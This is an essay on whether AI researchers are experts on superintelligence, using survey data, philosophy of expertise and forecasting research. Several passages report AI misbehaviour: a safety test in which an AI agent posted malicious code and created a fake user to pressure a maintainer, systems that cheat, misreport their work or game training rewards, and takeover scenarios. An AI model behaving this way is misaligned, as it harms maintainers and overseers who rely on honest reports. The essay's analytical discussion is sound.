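# Whether AI researchers are experts on superintelligence, and the comparison with expert opinion on religion

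## The question and the people it is about

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that far outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest", a definition that *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) takes from a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. No such system exists today. Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) expect one within a few years, others think it is decades off, and a few doubt that it can exist at all. Reporters and politicians who want to know whether and when it will arrive tend to ask AI researchers, assuming that the people who make a technology know how it will develop. That assumption needs checking, because someone can know a great deal about training neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind modern AI, without having any particular skill at predicting what those networks will do in ten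 years.

Bostrom's wording doesn't specify which humans the machine has to outperform. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, set a harder test in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), requiring the system to be more capable than large organisations of people. A machine that outperformed every individual scientist but not a whole research institute could satisfy Bostrom's wording but would fail their test.

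Surveys mostly ask about an earlier milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether automation is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it. It also asked about full automation of labour, which applies the same test to whole occupations. Müller and Bostrom had earlier set a lower bar for HLMI, a machine that can at least match a typical person in most professions, so two surveys can use the same abbreviation but measure different things.

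### From HLMI to superintelligence

The best-known route to superintelligence is the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. Good imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and people would fall far behind.

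Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give a modern version in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. As AI systems get better at AI research, a company gains a larger and faster research workforce, because it can run many copies at once. That workforce then produces better systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Chan and colleagues estimate that once systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. A company can also put an improved program to work almost immediately, while better chips take years to design and manufacture.

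Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Ord writes the standard model as dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is the ability of the AI, k is a constant and r measures these returns. Ability grows exponentially when r equals 1 and more slowly when r is below 1. When r is above 1, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and in the model A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally; the usual view is that some limit takes over first and the curve flattens, possibly at a very high level. He adds that each cycle takes time, and that the runaway case requires this time to shrink towards zero.

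Chan and colleagues use a closely related measure, also with a threshold of 1, and cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If those figures held after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. But experiments use scarce computing power, data may run short, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a single training run can last three months or more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, which seems right.

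An intelligence explosion requires machines that can do AI research, not necessarily HLMI. Chan and colleagues think this research may well be automated before most other jobs. A system could in principle start improving its successors before robots can do physical work such as plumbing well.

### Four questions that get run together

"What do experts think about superintelligence?" can mean any of these:

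- Is it possible?
- When would it come?
- How fast would it follow HLMI?
- Would it be good or bad for people?

People combine the answers in different ways. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees agreed that AI could come to improve itself repeatedly but disagreed about when. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) accepts that AI is heading where the believers say, but is sceptical about how fast and how far it will go.

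Changing the time frame of a question can turn a sceptical answer into a confident one. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within a given time after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median answer was 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. A journalist could use a real figure from this survey to report either that experts doubt superintelligence or that they expect it.

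### The groups called experts

The word "expert" covers at least five groups here. AI researchers publish or work on AI methods, whatever they think about superintelligence. Staff of the leading AI companies see systems and internal data that outsiders do not. Safety specialists work mainly on the risks of advanced AI. Forecasters make predictions for a living or in tournaments, and a few, called superforecasters, have a measured record of unusual accuracy. Philosophers such as Bostrom and Ord supplied several of the definitions and arguments that the other groups use.

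The choice of respondents matters in a survey, and researchers have argued about it for years. The computer scientist Toby Walsh complained that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents were leading AI experts. The largest group, Walsh (2017) noted in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, was 72 people from a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the part of the field that aims to build general intelligence. Most AI research at the time had narrower aims, such as playing Go or reading mammograms. Walsh's complaint has some merit, but an AI researcher who works on mammograms may never have thought much about general intelligence. Grace and colleagues describe their own respondents, all published researchers, as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

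The groups also overlap. Paul Christiano, whose warnings come up below, helped to invent a standard way of training AI on human ratings while at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, runs a research centre on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and recently joined OpenAI's board. He is an AI researcher, a company insider and a safety specialist, so a reporter can pick whichever label suits the story. The paper by Chan and colleagues has a similar mix of authors, including university scientists, OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of its rival Anthropic and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves.

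### How both sides use authority

In a May 2015 Marginal Revolution post, *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam asked why anyone should listen to Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates about killer AI, since none of them was an AI researcher. He quoted four AI researchers. Oren Etzioni said the fear comes from confusing intelligence with having goals of one's own. Michael Littman called predictions of computers "suddenly waking up" unrealistic. Yann LeCun said that most people who worry about an AI removing its own safeguards are not AI researchers. Andrew Ng said that most people he talks to do not think the field is on a path to consciousness. Naam admitted that he was not an AI researcher either, though he had managed some AI researchers.

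None of the four quotations includes a date for superintelligence or an estimate of how fast it would follow HLMI. Etzioni and Littman discuss danger, and Ng discusses consciousness, which a machine might not need in order to outperform people.

The blogger Scott Alexander answered the same month in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He accused Naam of cherry-picking and countered with a list of ten living researchers, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. He also added Good and Alan Turing. Everyone on the list had to be eminent and to have made strong statements about extreme risk or a coming "singularity", a loose word for runaway technological change. Because Alexander chose people for their statements, the list shows that such researchers existed but not how common they were. It also mixes people who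 were worried with people who only expected something big, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs.

Alexander did not think the two camps were far apart. Both thought human-level AI was a long way off, neither wanted to ban research, and LeCun himself had said people should think about precautions. Within days the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, recommended the list to its readers as a guide to what AI researchers believe (Krakovna 2015, *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*).

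Michael Winikoff (2017), a professor of information science at the University of Otago, made the same argument as Naam in a New Zealand newspaper debate. He objected to an article that called the physicist Max Tegmark an AI expert, and wrote that he would not go to a dentist for general health advice or ask a physicist how to build a bridge. He acknowledged that experts can be wrong and outsiders right. But he also claimed that people with relevant expertise are "generally skeptical of the possibility of superintelligence", and his evidence does not support that.

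The evidence was a line from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reported that researchers saw explosive progress after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as "possible but improbable". The researchers gave a median probability of 10% that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks two years after HLMI. This estimate is about speed, so a respondent could give 10% and still be certain that superintelligence will come eventually.

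Winikoff also questioned whether superintelligence is possible, on grounds that do not depend on anyone's credentials. Physics and mathematics limit what computers can do, so intelligence may have a ceiling too, much as a falling body stops accelerating when air resistance balances its weight. That may be true, but the ceiling need not be anywhere near human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group of safety specialists, answers with the example of the board game Go, where programs went in about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Go is one narrow game, so this example is suggestive at best.

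By then, some eminent researchers were also on the worried side. Bensinger and colleagues cite a warning about extinction signed by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom they describe as the three most cited living AI scientists. In 2015 the press often presented Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as a voice of restraint, but he has since co-written the paper in which Chan and colleagues urge governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion.

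The most prominent recent case is the Hinton Lectures, which Hinton hosted in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of neural networks, said that he and his peers had spent their careers assuming that more intelligent networks would be good. Shivaune Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* for Forbes Australia that he now thinks superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Christiano, who gave the lectures, told the audience he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the next three years.

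Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge and that people who wanted to stop them would be powerless. Wells (2026) records in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" over three years if development goes on as fast as possible. His worry starts with training, where companies reward AI systems for high scores and a system can learn to get the score without doing what people wanted. He pointed to a safety test in which an AI agent posted malicious code to a real software project and then created a fake user to pressure the project's maintainer.

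In an interview a week later, Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down, and about a 10% chance of an AI takeover in that time (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He therefore treats the date and the danger as separate matters. He also said he was speaking for himself, and few people share his view that companies should stop improving their training methods for now. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that Christiano's standing gives his words "considerable weight" (Häggström, 2026, *Timelines are getting crazy short*). It is less clear how much weight they deserve, and on which of the four questions.

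### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI now does some things that the sceptics of 2015 would have thought were far off. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams calls perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems were writing over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. AI systems also complete research tasks that take human experts hours or days.

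HLMI has not arrived. AI systems still fail at some debugging that experienced researchers can do, and they sometimes cheat or misreport their work. They also can't yet fold laundry at roughly human speed, which Ege Erdil predicted for 2027 in a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo. Both are best known for their forecasts about AI. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automated research had not yet reached the level an explosion requires, though newer systems were probably getting close.

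### The comparison with religion

A reader of Alexander's 2015 post offered a reason to discount his whole list. The reader wrote that many astrophysicists believe in microbes on Mars, but that people who are hopeful about such things are more likely to enter the field. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because a group's members did not join it at random. Alexander replied that dismissing AI researchers as biased and outsiders as ignorant leaves nobody to trust. Another reader thought that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons.

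Critics of belief in superintelligence make the same point by comparing it to religion. Philosophers of religion know the arguments about whether God exists very well. But if many of them chose the subject because they already believed, a count of their opinions may reflect who takes up the philosophy of religion more than whether God exists. The critics say the same of safety specialists and superintelligence. The vocabulary makes the comparison more appealing to them, as Ord remarks that futurists often use the word "singularity" with "an almost mystical undertone". However, sceptics may have stayed out of either field because they already disbelieved, and the reason someone first came to hold a belief does not settle whether it is true. The comparison depends on whether specialists held their beliefs before choosing their careers, and on what a specialist in either subject can be said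 to know.

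## What makes an opinion an expert one

An AI researcher may be an expert on superintelligence in one sense of the word but not in another. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) separates a field's primary questions, the ones its members want to answer, from its secondary questions, which are about the existing evidence and what prominent people make of it. An expert in the strong sense knows an unusual amount about both and has the skill to work out true answers to new questions. An expert in the weak sense only needs to know the evidence and arguments thoroughly. Goldman imagines two people with opposite views on a field's primary questions, one largely right and the other largely wrong. The one who is largely wrong can be an expert only in the weak sense, however much they have read.

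Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, made a similar distinction in *Is my view contrarian?* (2014). Performance expertise means reliably better results than other people on representative tasks, such as more accurate forecasts. Scholastic expertise means thorough knowledge of the arguments and evidence, without proof of better answers. He thought AI researchers knew current methods well, especially in their own subfields, but had usually read and thought little about the long-term effects of AGI. The people who had done that reading, whom he called "AGI impact experts", had no standard credential. They also had no special record of predicting long-term AI outcomes, or even short-term events in politics and technology. He classed them as scholastic experts only, and admitted that this included himself. Muehlhauser expected AGI to turn out very badly, so his argument weakened his own side's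 claim to expertise, which makes it easier to trust.

A later survey supports what he said about AI researchers. Only 7.6% of the researchers who answered Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, and 10.3% about its social effects. Grace and colleagues find this reassuring, because it suggests the survey did not mainly attract people with an ideological stake in the subject. But it also suggests that most respondents lacked even scholastic expertise on timing.

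### How an outsider can choose between experts

Goldman's main problem is that of a novice who hears two experts disagree and cannot judge the subject alone. He lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each
- what third parties think of their competence, including degrees and other credentials
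- their interests and biases
- their track records

Novices usually can't check an expert's premises, but they may notice that one expert has an answer to every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman counts this as a sign of greater expertise, though a weak one, since a practised debater can look better informed than she is. The test may work better for superintelligence than for most technical subjects, because much of the argument is in ordinary language that a patient outsider can follow.

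Counting heads is easier, but Goldman shows that a second expert may add nothing to the first. He uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let H be the claim in dispute, and let X and Y stand for the facts that the first and second experts believe it. The weight of their joint opinion is

P(X | H) × P(Y | X and H) ÷ [P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and not H)]

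where the upright bar means "given". If the second expert simply copies the first, both terms containing Y on the left of a bar equal 1, and only the first expert's weight remains. The terms also cancel if the second expert follows the first only 40% of the time, provided that the figure is the same whether H is true or false. To add weight, the second expert must have had some chance of catching the first one's mistake.

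Suppose H starts at even odds, and each expert is twice as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. One expert's agreement raises the probability of H to 67%, and agreement from ten independent experts raises it to 99.9%. If nine of the ten just adopt the first expert's opinion, the probability stays at 67%.

AI researchers fall somewhere in between. They read the same papers and go to the same conferences, and Goldman thinks it is extremely common for two people in the same field to have been influenced by the same third person or group. Hinton's change of mind may have swayed many other researchers, and LeCun's doubts may have swayed many the other way. A count of opinions can also depend on who is polled. Muehlhauser cites polls at two conferences on the foundations of quantum physics, which asked when a useful quantum computer would exist. Nobody at the 2011 conference chose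 50 to 100 years, but 21% did at the other conference two years later.

Credentials are also a form of agreement, in Goldman's view, because established experts award them to people who have learned the methods and facts those experts consider basic. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone can do machine learning. No comparable qualification exists for superintelligence, and Hinton's Nobel Prize does not serve as one.

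On interests, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. This kind of evidence helps most when only one side has something to gain, but in the AI debate nearly everyone does. Company staff often own shares that gain value if people expect great things of AI, safety specialists depend on donors who think the danger is real, and university researchers compete with both for money and attention.

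Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of the five. Ordinary people in 2000 could not say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. If an astronomer keeps getting such dates right, a novice who knows no astronomy can conclude that she has special knowledge, and can then give some credit to the people she trained. There are no past cases of superintelligence, so an outsider can only judge researchers by their predictions on related questions, such as when a machine would first beat people at some task. It is uncertain how far skill at those questions carries over to superintelligence.

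Some philosophers object that a novice needs a good deal of expertise to apply these tests. This is a real difficulty with AI, because a novice may mistake a long record of building successful systems for a track record of predicting AI's future.

### When experience turns into skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied professionals whose intuition works. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they write that they expected to disagree about experts but found that they mostly agreed.

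Researchers in Klein's tradition studied nurses in newborn intensive care units, who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could see who would do well, but reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

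Kahneman and Klein explain the difference with two conditions. The environment has to be regular, so that the signs a person notices predict what happens next, and the person needs a chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The nurses had both conditions. Someone who predicts the price of a single share has very little regularity to learn, because the price already reflects any useful public information. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is correct, since a mistaken one feels much the same.

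The two conditions apply to intuition, meaning judgments that come to mind without deliberate reasoning. A researcher who builds a forecast from an explicit model of computing costs is reasoning deliberately, and other people can check the model. A researcher who has never thought much about superintelligence and gives a year in a survey is probably relying on intuition. The conditions are therefore a bigger problem for survey answers than for detailed written forecasts.

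James Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already asked why psychologists reached such different verdicts on experts. He found that they had been studying different professions. Researchers on decision-making mostly looked at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists mostly looked at fields like physics, whose subject matter stays put. His review sorted professions by how well their experienced members performed:

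| Good performance | Poor performance | Good at some tasks, poor at others |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

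AI researchers are not in the table. Their work resembles physics when they change a training method and measure the result, but it is closer to intelligence analysis when they predict what companies and governments will have done by 2040.

Kahneman and Klein call the mixed pattern in the last column "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule in most professions. Auditors may be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman thinks this helps to explain overconfidence, because professionals gain confidence from plenty of feedback on short-term tasks and carry it over to long-term judgments, where feedback comes late and is hard to interpret. An AI researcher who usually predicts the next experiment correctly could easily become overconfident about the next twenty years in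 the same way.

Most specialists on judgment now accept some version of this view. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler report a clear consensus that such expertise exists but develops only under conditions that can be specified. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi is harsher in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, arguing that under uncertainty experts are not significantly more likely than novices to be right and have pretty much the same biases. This may be true of the professions in the middle column, but it would be hard to believe of astronomers or test pilots.

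### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the first large test of how well experts predict world politics, and published it in 2005 as a book, *Expert Political Judgment*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, growth in emerging markets and the risk of war. An online chapter about the book, also called *Expert Political Judgment*, describes the method. Each question had three possible outcomes, for example that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. The expert rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. Tetlock then waited to see what happened, and the project took almost 20 years.

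The experts Tetlock studied were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. He called those with a strong need for firm answers "hedgehogs" and those who could do without them "foxes", and the foxes did better. The most extreme hedgehogs were especially likely to resist admitting mistakes and to overrate their accuracy on long-range forecasts within their own specialty. This gives some reason to doubt that a specialist with one big theory of AI will be the best guide to where it leads.

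Tetlock's experts did no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein take this as a sign that history is too complex for anyone to forecast that far ahead. They argue that the twentieth century would have been very different if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can tell how.

There are two good reasons not to read too much into the study. Tetlock and colleagues point out that it gave participants little incentive to do their best, since it had no public winners or losers and Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part. A post on the economics site Econlib (2005) added that Tetlock had asked about controversial questions and had not tested the core findings on which experts agree. The study therefore doesn't cast doubt on what AI researchers know about training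 a neural network, but the arrival date of superintelligence is as controversial as any question Tetlock asked.

Tetlock's later tournaments did identify forecasters with lasting skill, but the questions were generally about events more than a month but less than a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. AI Impacts is the research group behind the survey by Grace and colleagues, which covers dates decades away.

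### Judging outside one's field

Naam and Winikoff both objected to physicists passing as experts on AI. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls this fault epistemic trespassing, and analyses it in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019). A trespasser is competent in one field and passes judgment in another without the competence it requires. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace and later claimed that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the idea and concluded that it did not work. Trespassers may lack the other field's evidence, the skills to assess it, or both, and they are badly placed to notice what they are missing.

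Ballantyne calls questions that no single field can answer "hybridized questions", and they make trespassing hard to avoid. Questions about superintelligence are a clear example. Stephen Hawking was trespassing when he talked about machine learning, and so is an AI researcher who predicts how governments will respond to AI, or a philosopher who predicts the supply of chips. A trespasser could argue that skills sometimes transfer, since several leading AI researchers trained as physicists. Ballantyne accepts that skills can transfer, but thinks trespassers should usually be less confident than they are.

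### A superintelligence forecast in parts

Suppose an AI researcher predicts that superintelligence will exist by 2036 and will have goals that people did not want. The prediction depends on at least five things: how much computing power will be available, how much better the algorithms will get, how far AI will automate AI research, what investors and governments will do, and what goals the resulting system will have. AI researchers get much more practice and feedback on some of these than on others.

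AI researchers get the most feedback on algorithms. When they change a training method, they learn within hours or months whether the change helped, and they repeat this throughout their careers. Some predictions of this kind are precise. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final training score from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But that score measured how well the model predicted text, and no formula converts it into a measure of the ability to run a company or a laboratory. Researchers also get less feedback about longer periods, because they see many experiments a year but only three or four decades of progress in a lifetime.

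AI researchers know what their own training runs cost and how much more computing power they could use. They do not build chip factories or power stations, so engineers and energy analysts are probably better judges of how fast the supply can grow. If the trend is steady, a simple formula may predict growth better than any of them. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgment with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, while 65 showed no difference. Such formulas need many similar past cases, which exist for computing trends but not for superintelligence.

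Automated AI research is harder to classify. Staff at the leading companies see every day how much of their own work AI systems can do, and university researchers and outsiders mostly lack this quick feedback. But that feedback is about today's systems. Whether progress would keep speeding up after full automation depends on the returns to research (r in Ord's model) at a level of automation that nobody has yet observed.

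Investment and politics are much like the subjects Tetlock asked about. Investors might stop funding AI, a war might cut off the supply of chips, or governments might order a pause. AI researchers have no special practice at judging such things, and the political experts in Tetlock's study, who did, performed badly.

Feedback about an AI system's goals may be misleading. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for situations that teach people the wrong lesson. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling each patient's tongue without washing his hands, which gave them the disease and confirmed his hunch. A researcher who sees an AI system behave well in tests may also learn the wrong lesson, if training has rewarded the system for whatever looks good to testers. Safety specialists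 study this problem, which gives them scholastic expertise and some practice on present systems, but no practice on a superintelligent one.

These parts are not a strict chain, since better algorithms can make up for fewer chips. But one badly judged part can still spoil a forecast. Suppose all five things have to go a certain way, and the researcher gives each an 80% chance, assuming the others do. The chance of all five is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the researcher is right about four of them but the true figure for politics is 40%, an error that skill with algorithms would not reveal, the total drops to about 16%.

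### Rutherford and Szilard

Nuclear energy is a useful test because the outcome is known. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the day, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times*. By his own account, he was crossing a street soon afterwards when he thought of a way to do it. If a neutron split an atom that then released two neutrons, those could split two more atoms, then four, then eight. He applied for a patent in 1934. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and a reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction in December 1942, nine years after the speech.

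Rutherford's forecast also had parts, and he was an expert on some of them. His laboratory had spent years firing particles at atomic nuclei. Nearly all the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. He was right about that and had excellent feedback on it, but he had no feedback on self-sustaining reactions, because nobody had produced one and his colleague James Chadwick had discovered the neutron only the year before. He mistakenly extended a sound judgment about existing methods to every possible method, which is the sort of error one would expect if expertise is fractionated.

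Szilard was a physicist too, so the story does not show that outsiders beat experts. His foresight was also incomplete, since he did not know which element would work. His early candidate, beryllium, failed, and by late 1938 he had nearly given up. People also retell the story because Szilard was right, and forget the inventors who announced new sources of energy that never came. A believer in superintelligence can fairly use Rutherford to show that an eminent researcher's "never" may cover only the methods that researcher has tried, but his example gives no reason to think that today's sceptics are wrong.

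### Why surveys ask AI researchers anyway

Grace and colleagues concede most of this. They say their respondents are not forecasting experts and may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI. They add that the answers differ so much that few respondents can be close to the truth, and that small changes in a question's wording change the results a lot, even when its content stays the same (a framing effect). Shanteau and another psychologist, David Weiss, proposed that when nobody can yet check the answers, an expert should at least judge similar cases similarly. AI researchers as a group do not clearly pass this minimum test on the timing of HLMI.

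Grace and colleagues survey AI researchers anyway because people who know the technology and have watched it progress are among the best placed to make an educated guess. No established method exists for forecasts like these, so Grace and colleagues want to combine the survey with other imperfect evidence, including trends, prediction markets, professional forecasters and reference classes (sets of past cases used to judge how likely a new claim is). This defence is reasonable, and it is strongest for the narrower questions. The survey also asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or fine-tuning a language model, and several of these are close to what AI researchers do at work.

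They also point out that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate, which is true when the errors are independent and cancel out. Goldman's problem with followers applies here too, because researchers who learned from the same people may share the same errors. If most of them misjudge politics in the same direction, asking another thousand will not correct the average.

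## What surveys of AI researchers have found

Most surveys of AI researchers are about when machines will match or outperform people at work. Only a few cover superintelligence, and those are mostly about how soon it would follow high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which doesn't give a date for its arrival.

### Questions about superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied (31%). The four groups they invited gave quite different median chances of superintelligence within two and thirty years of HLMI:

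| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Attendees of conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

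Walsh's complaint about this sample matters here, because attendees of the AGI conferences sent in 42% of the replies and raised the overall figure to 75%. Müller and Bostrom had also organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended. In their summary, they write that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. This describes the AGI group fairly, but the most cited authors put the chance at about 50%.

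Oren Etzioni, one of the sceptics in Naam's post, did not trust this sample and ran his own poll in 2016. He wrote to the 193 distinguished members whom the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had named fellows, and 80 replied. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when it would arrive. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni added the last two groups and reported in *MIT Technology Review* that 92.5% of the fellows who replied placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. The article's headline was that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

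Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had not asked about threats. A researcher can also expect superintelligence to take more than 25 years and still worry about it. A fellow who expected it in 2045 had to choose the same answer as one who expected it in 2500, and so did anyone who shared the views of the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Someone with the opposite leanings to Etzioni could have used his data to announce that three quarters of leading AI researchers expect superintelligence. Dafoe and Russell were right to criticize the headline, but the poll is decent evidence that very few eminent researchers in 2016 expected superintelligence before 2041.

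AI Impacts has asked about an intelligence explosion in three surveys of published researchers, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. One question sets out an argument: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Respondents say how likely this argument is to be broadly correct. Two other questions ask what would happen within two and thirty years of HLMI. About 300 people answered each question in 2023, and Grace and colleagues report these medians:

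| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than people within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than people within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

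These numbers hardly changed in seven years, even though the field changed enormously. Many researchers may have no particular view of what follows HLMI and pick a round number or the middle option, which would keep the median stable however much the technology changed. This seems more likely than that researchers have a settled view.

Respondents also disagreed more than the medians suggest. In 2016, 12% gave the argument more than an 80% chance of being broadly correct and 26% gave it 20% or less, according to Scott Alexander's summary on Slate Star Codex. (Alexander disclosed that the survey's lead author was his girlfriend.) He was puzzled that about 40% seemed to think the argument more likely right than wrong, when the median respondent gave only a 10% chance of vastly better AI within two years. The two questions differ in substance, since the first allows five years and concerns technology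 in general. But Alexander suspected that some respondents accepted the argument without expecting its conclusion, or didn't know what an intelligence explosion was.

None of these questions is about when superintelligence will arrive, but the answers imply a rough minimum probability for a given date. The 2023 survey's forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. If the chance of vastly superhuman AI within thirty years of HLMI is 60%, then the chance of having it by 2077 is at least 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. The chance would be higher because HLMI could also arrive after 2047 and still lead to vastly superhuman AI by 2077. This estimate is rough because it combines answers from different people and assumes that the 60% chance is the same whether HLMI arrives early or late.

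### When machines could do all human work

People have polled computer scientists about human-level AI for over fifty years. In 1973, the early AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Müller and Bostrom reproduce. In it, 1% expected computers with adult human intelligence in ten years, 17% said twenty years, 19% said fifty, and 25% said longer. Asked about the risk of machines taking over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. In 2006, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that founded the field, 41% of 123 voters said machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

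Müller and Bostrom's own respondents expected HLMI sooner, though that survey used a less demanding definition of it. Their median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. The mean date for a 50% chance was later, at 2081, because respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000 and a few very late answers pulled the mean up. The medians and the mean exclude answers of "never", which 4% of respondents gave for the 50% date and 16.5% for the 90% date.

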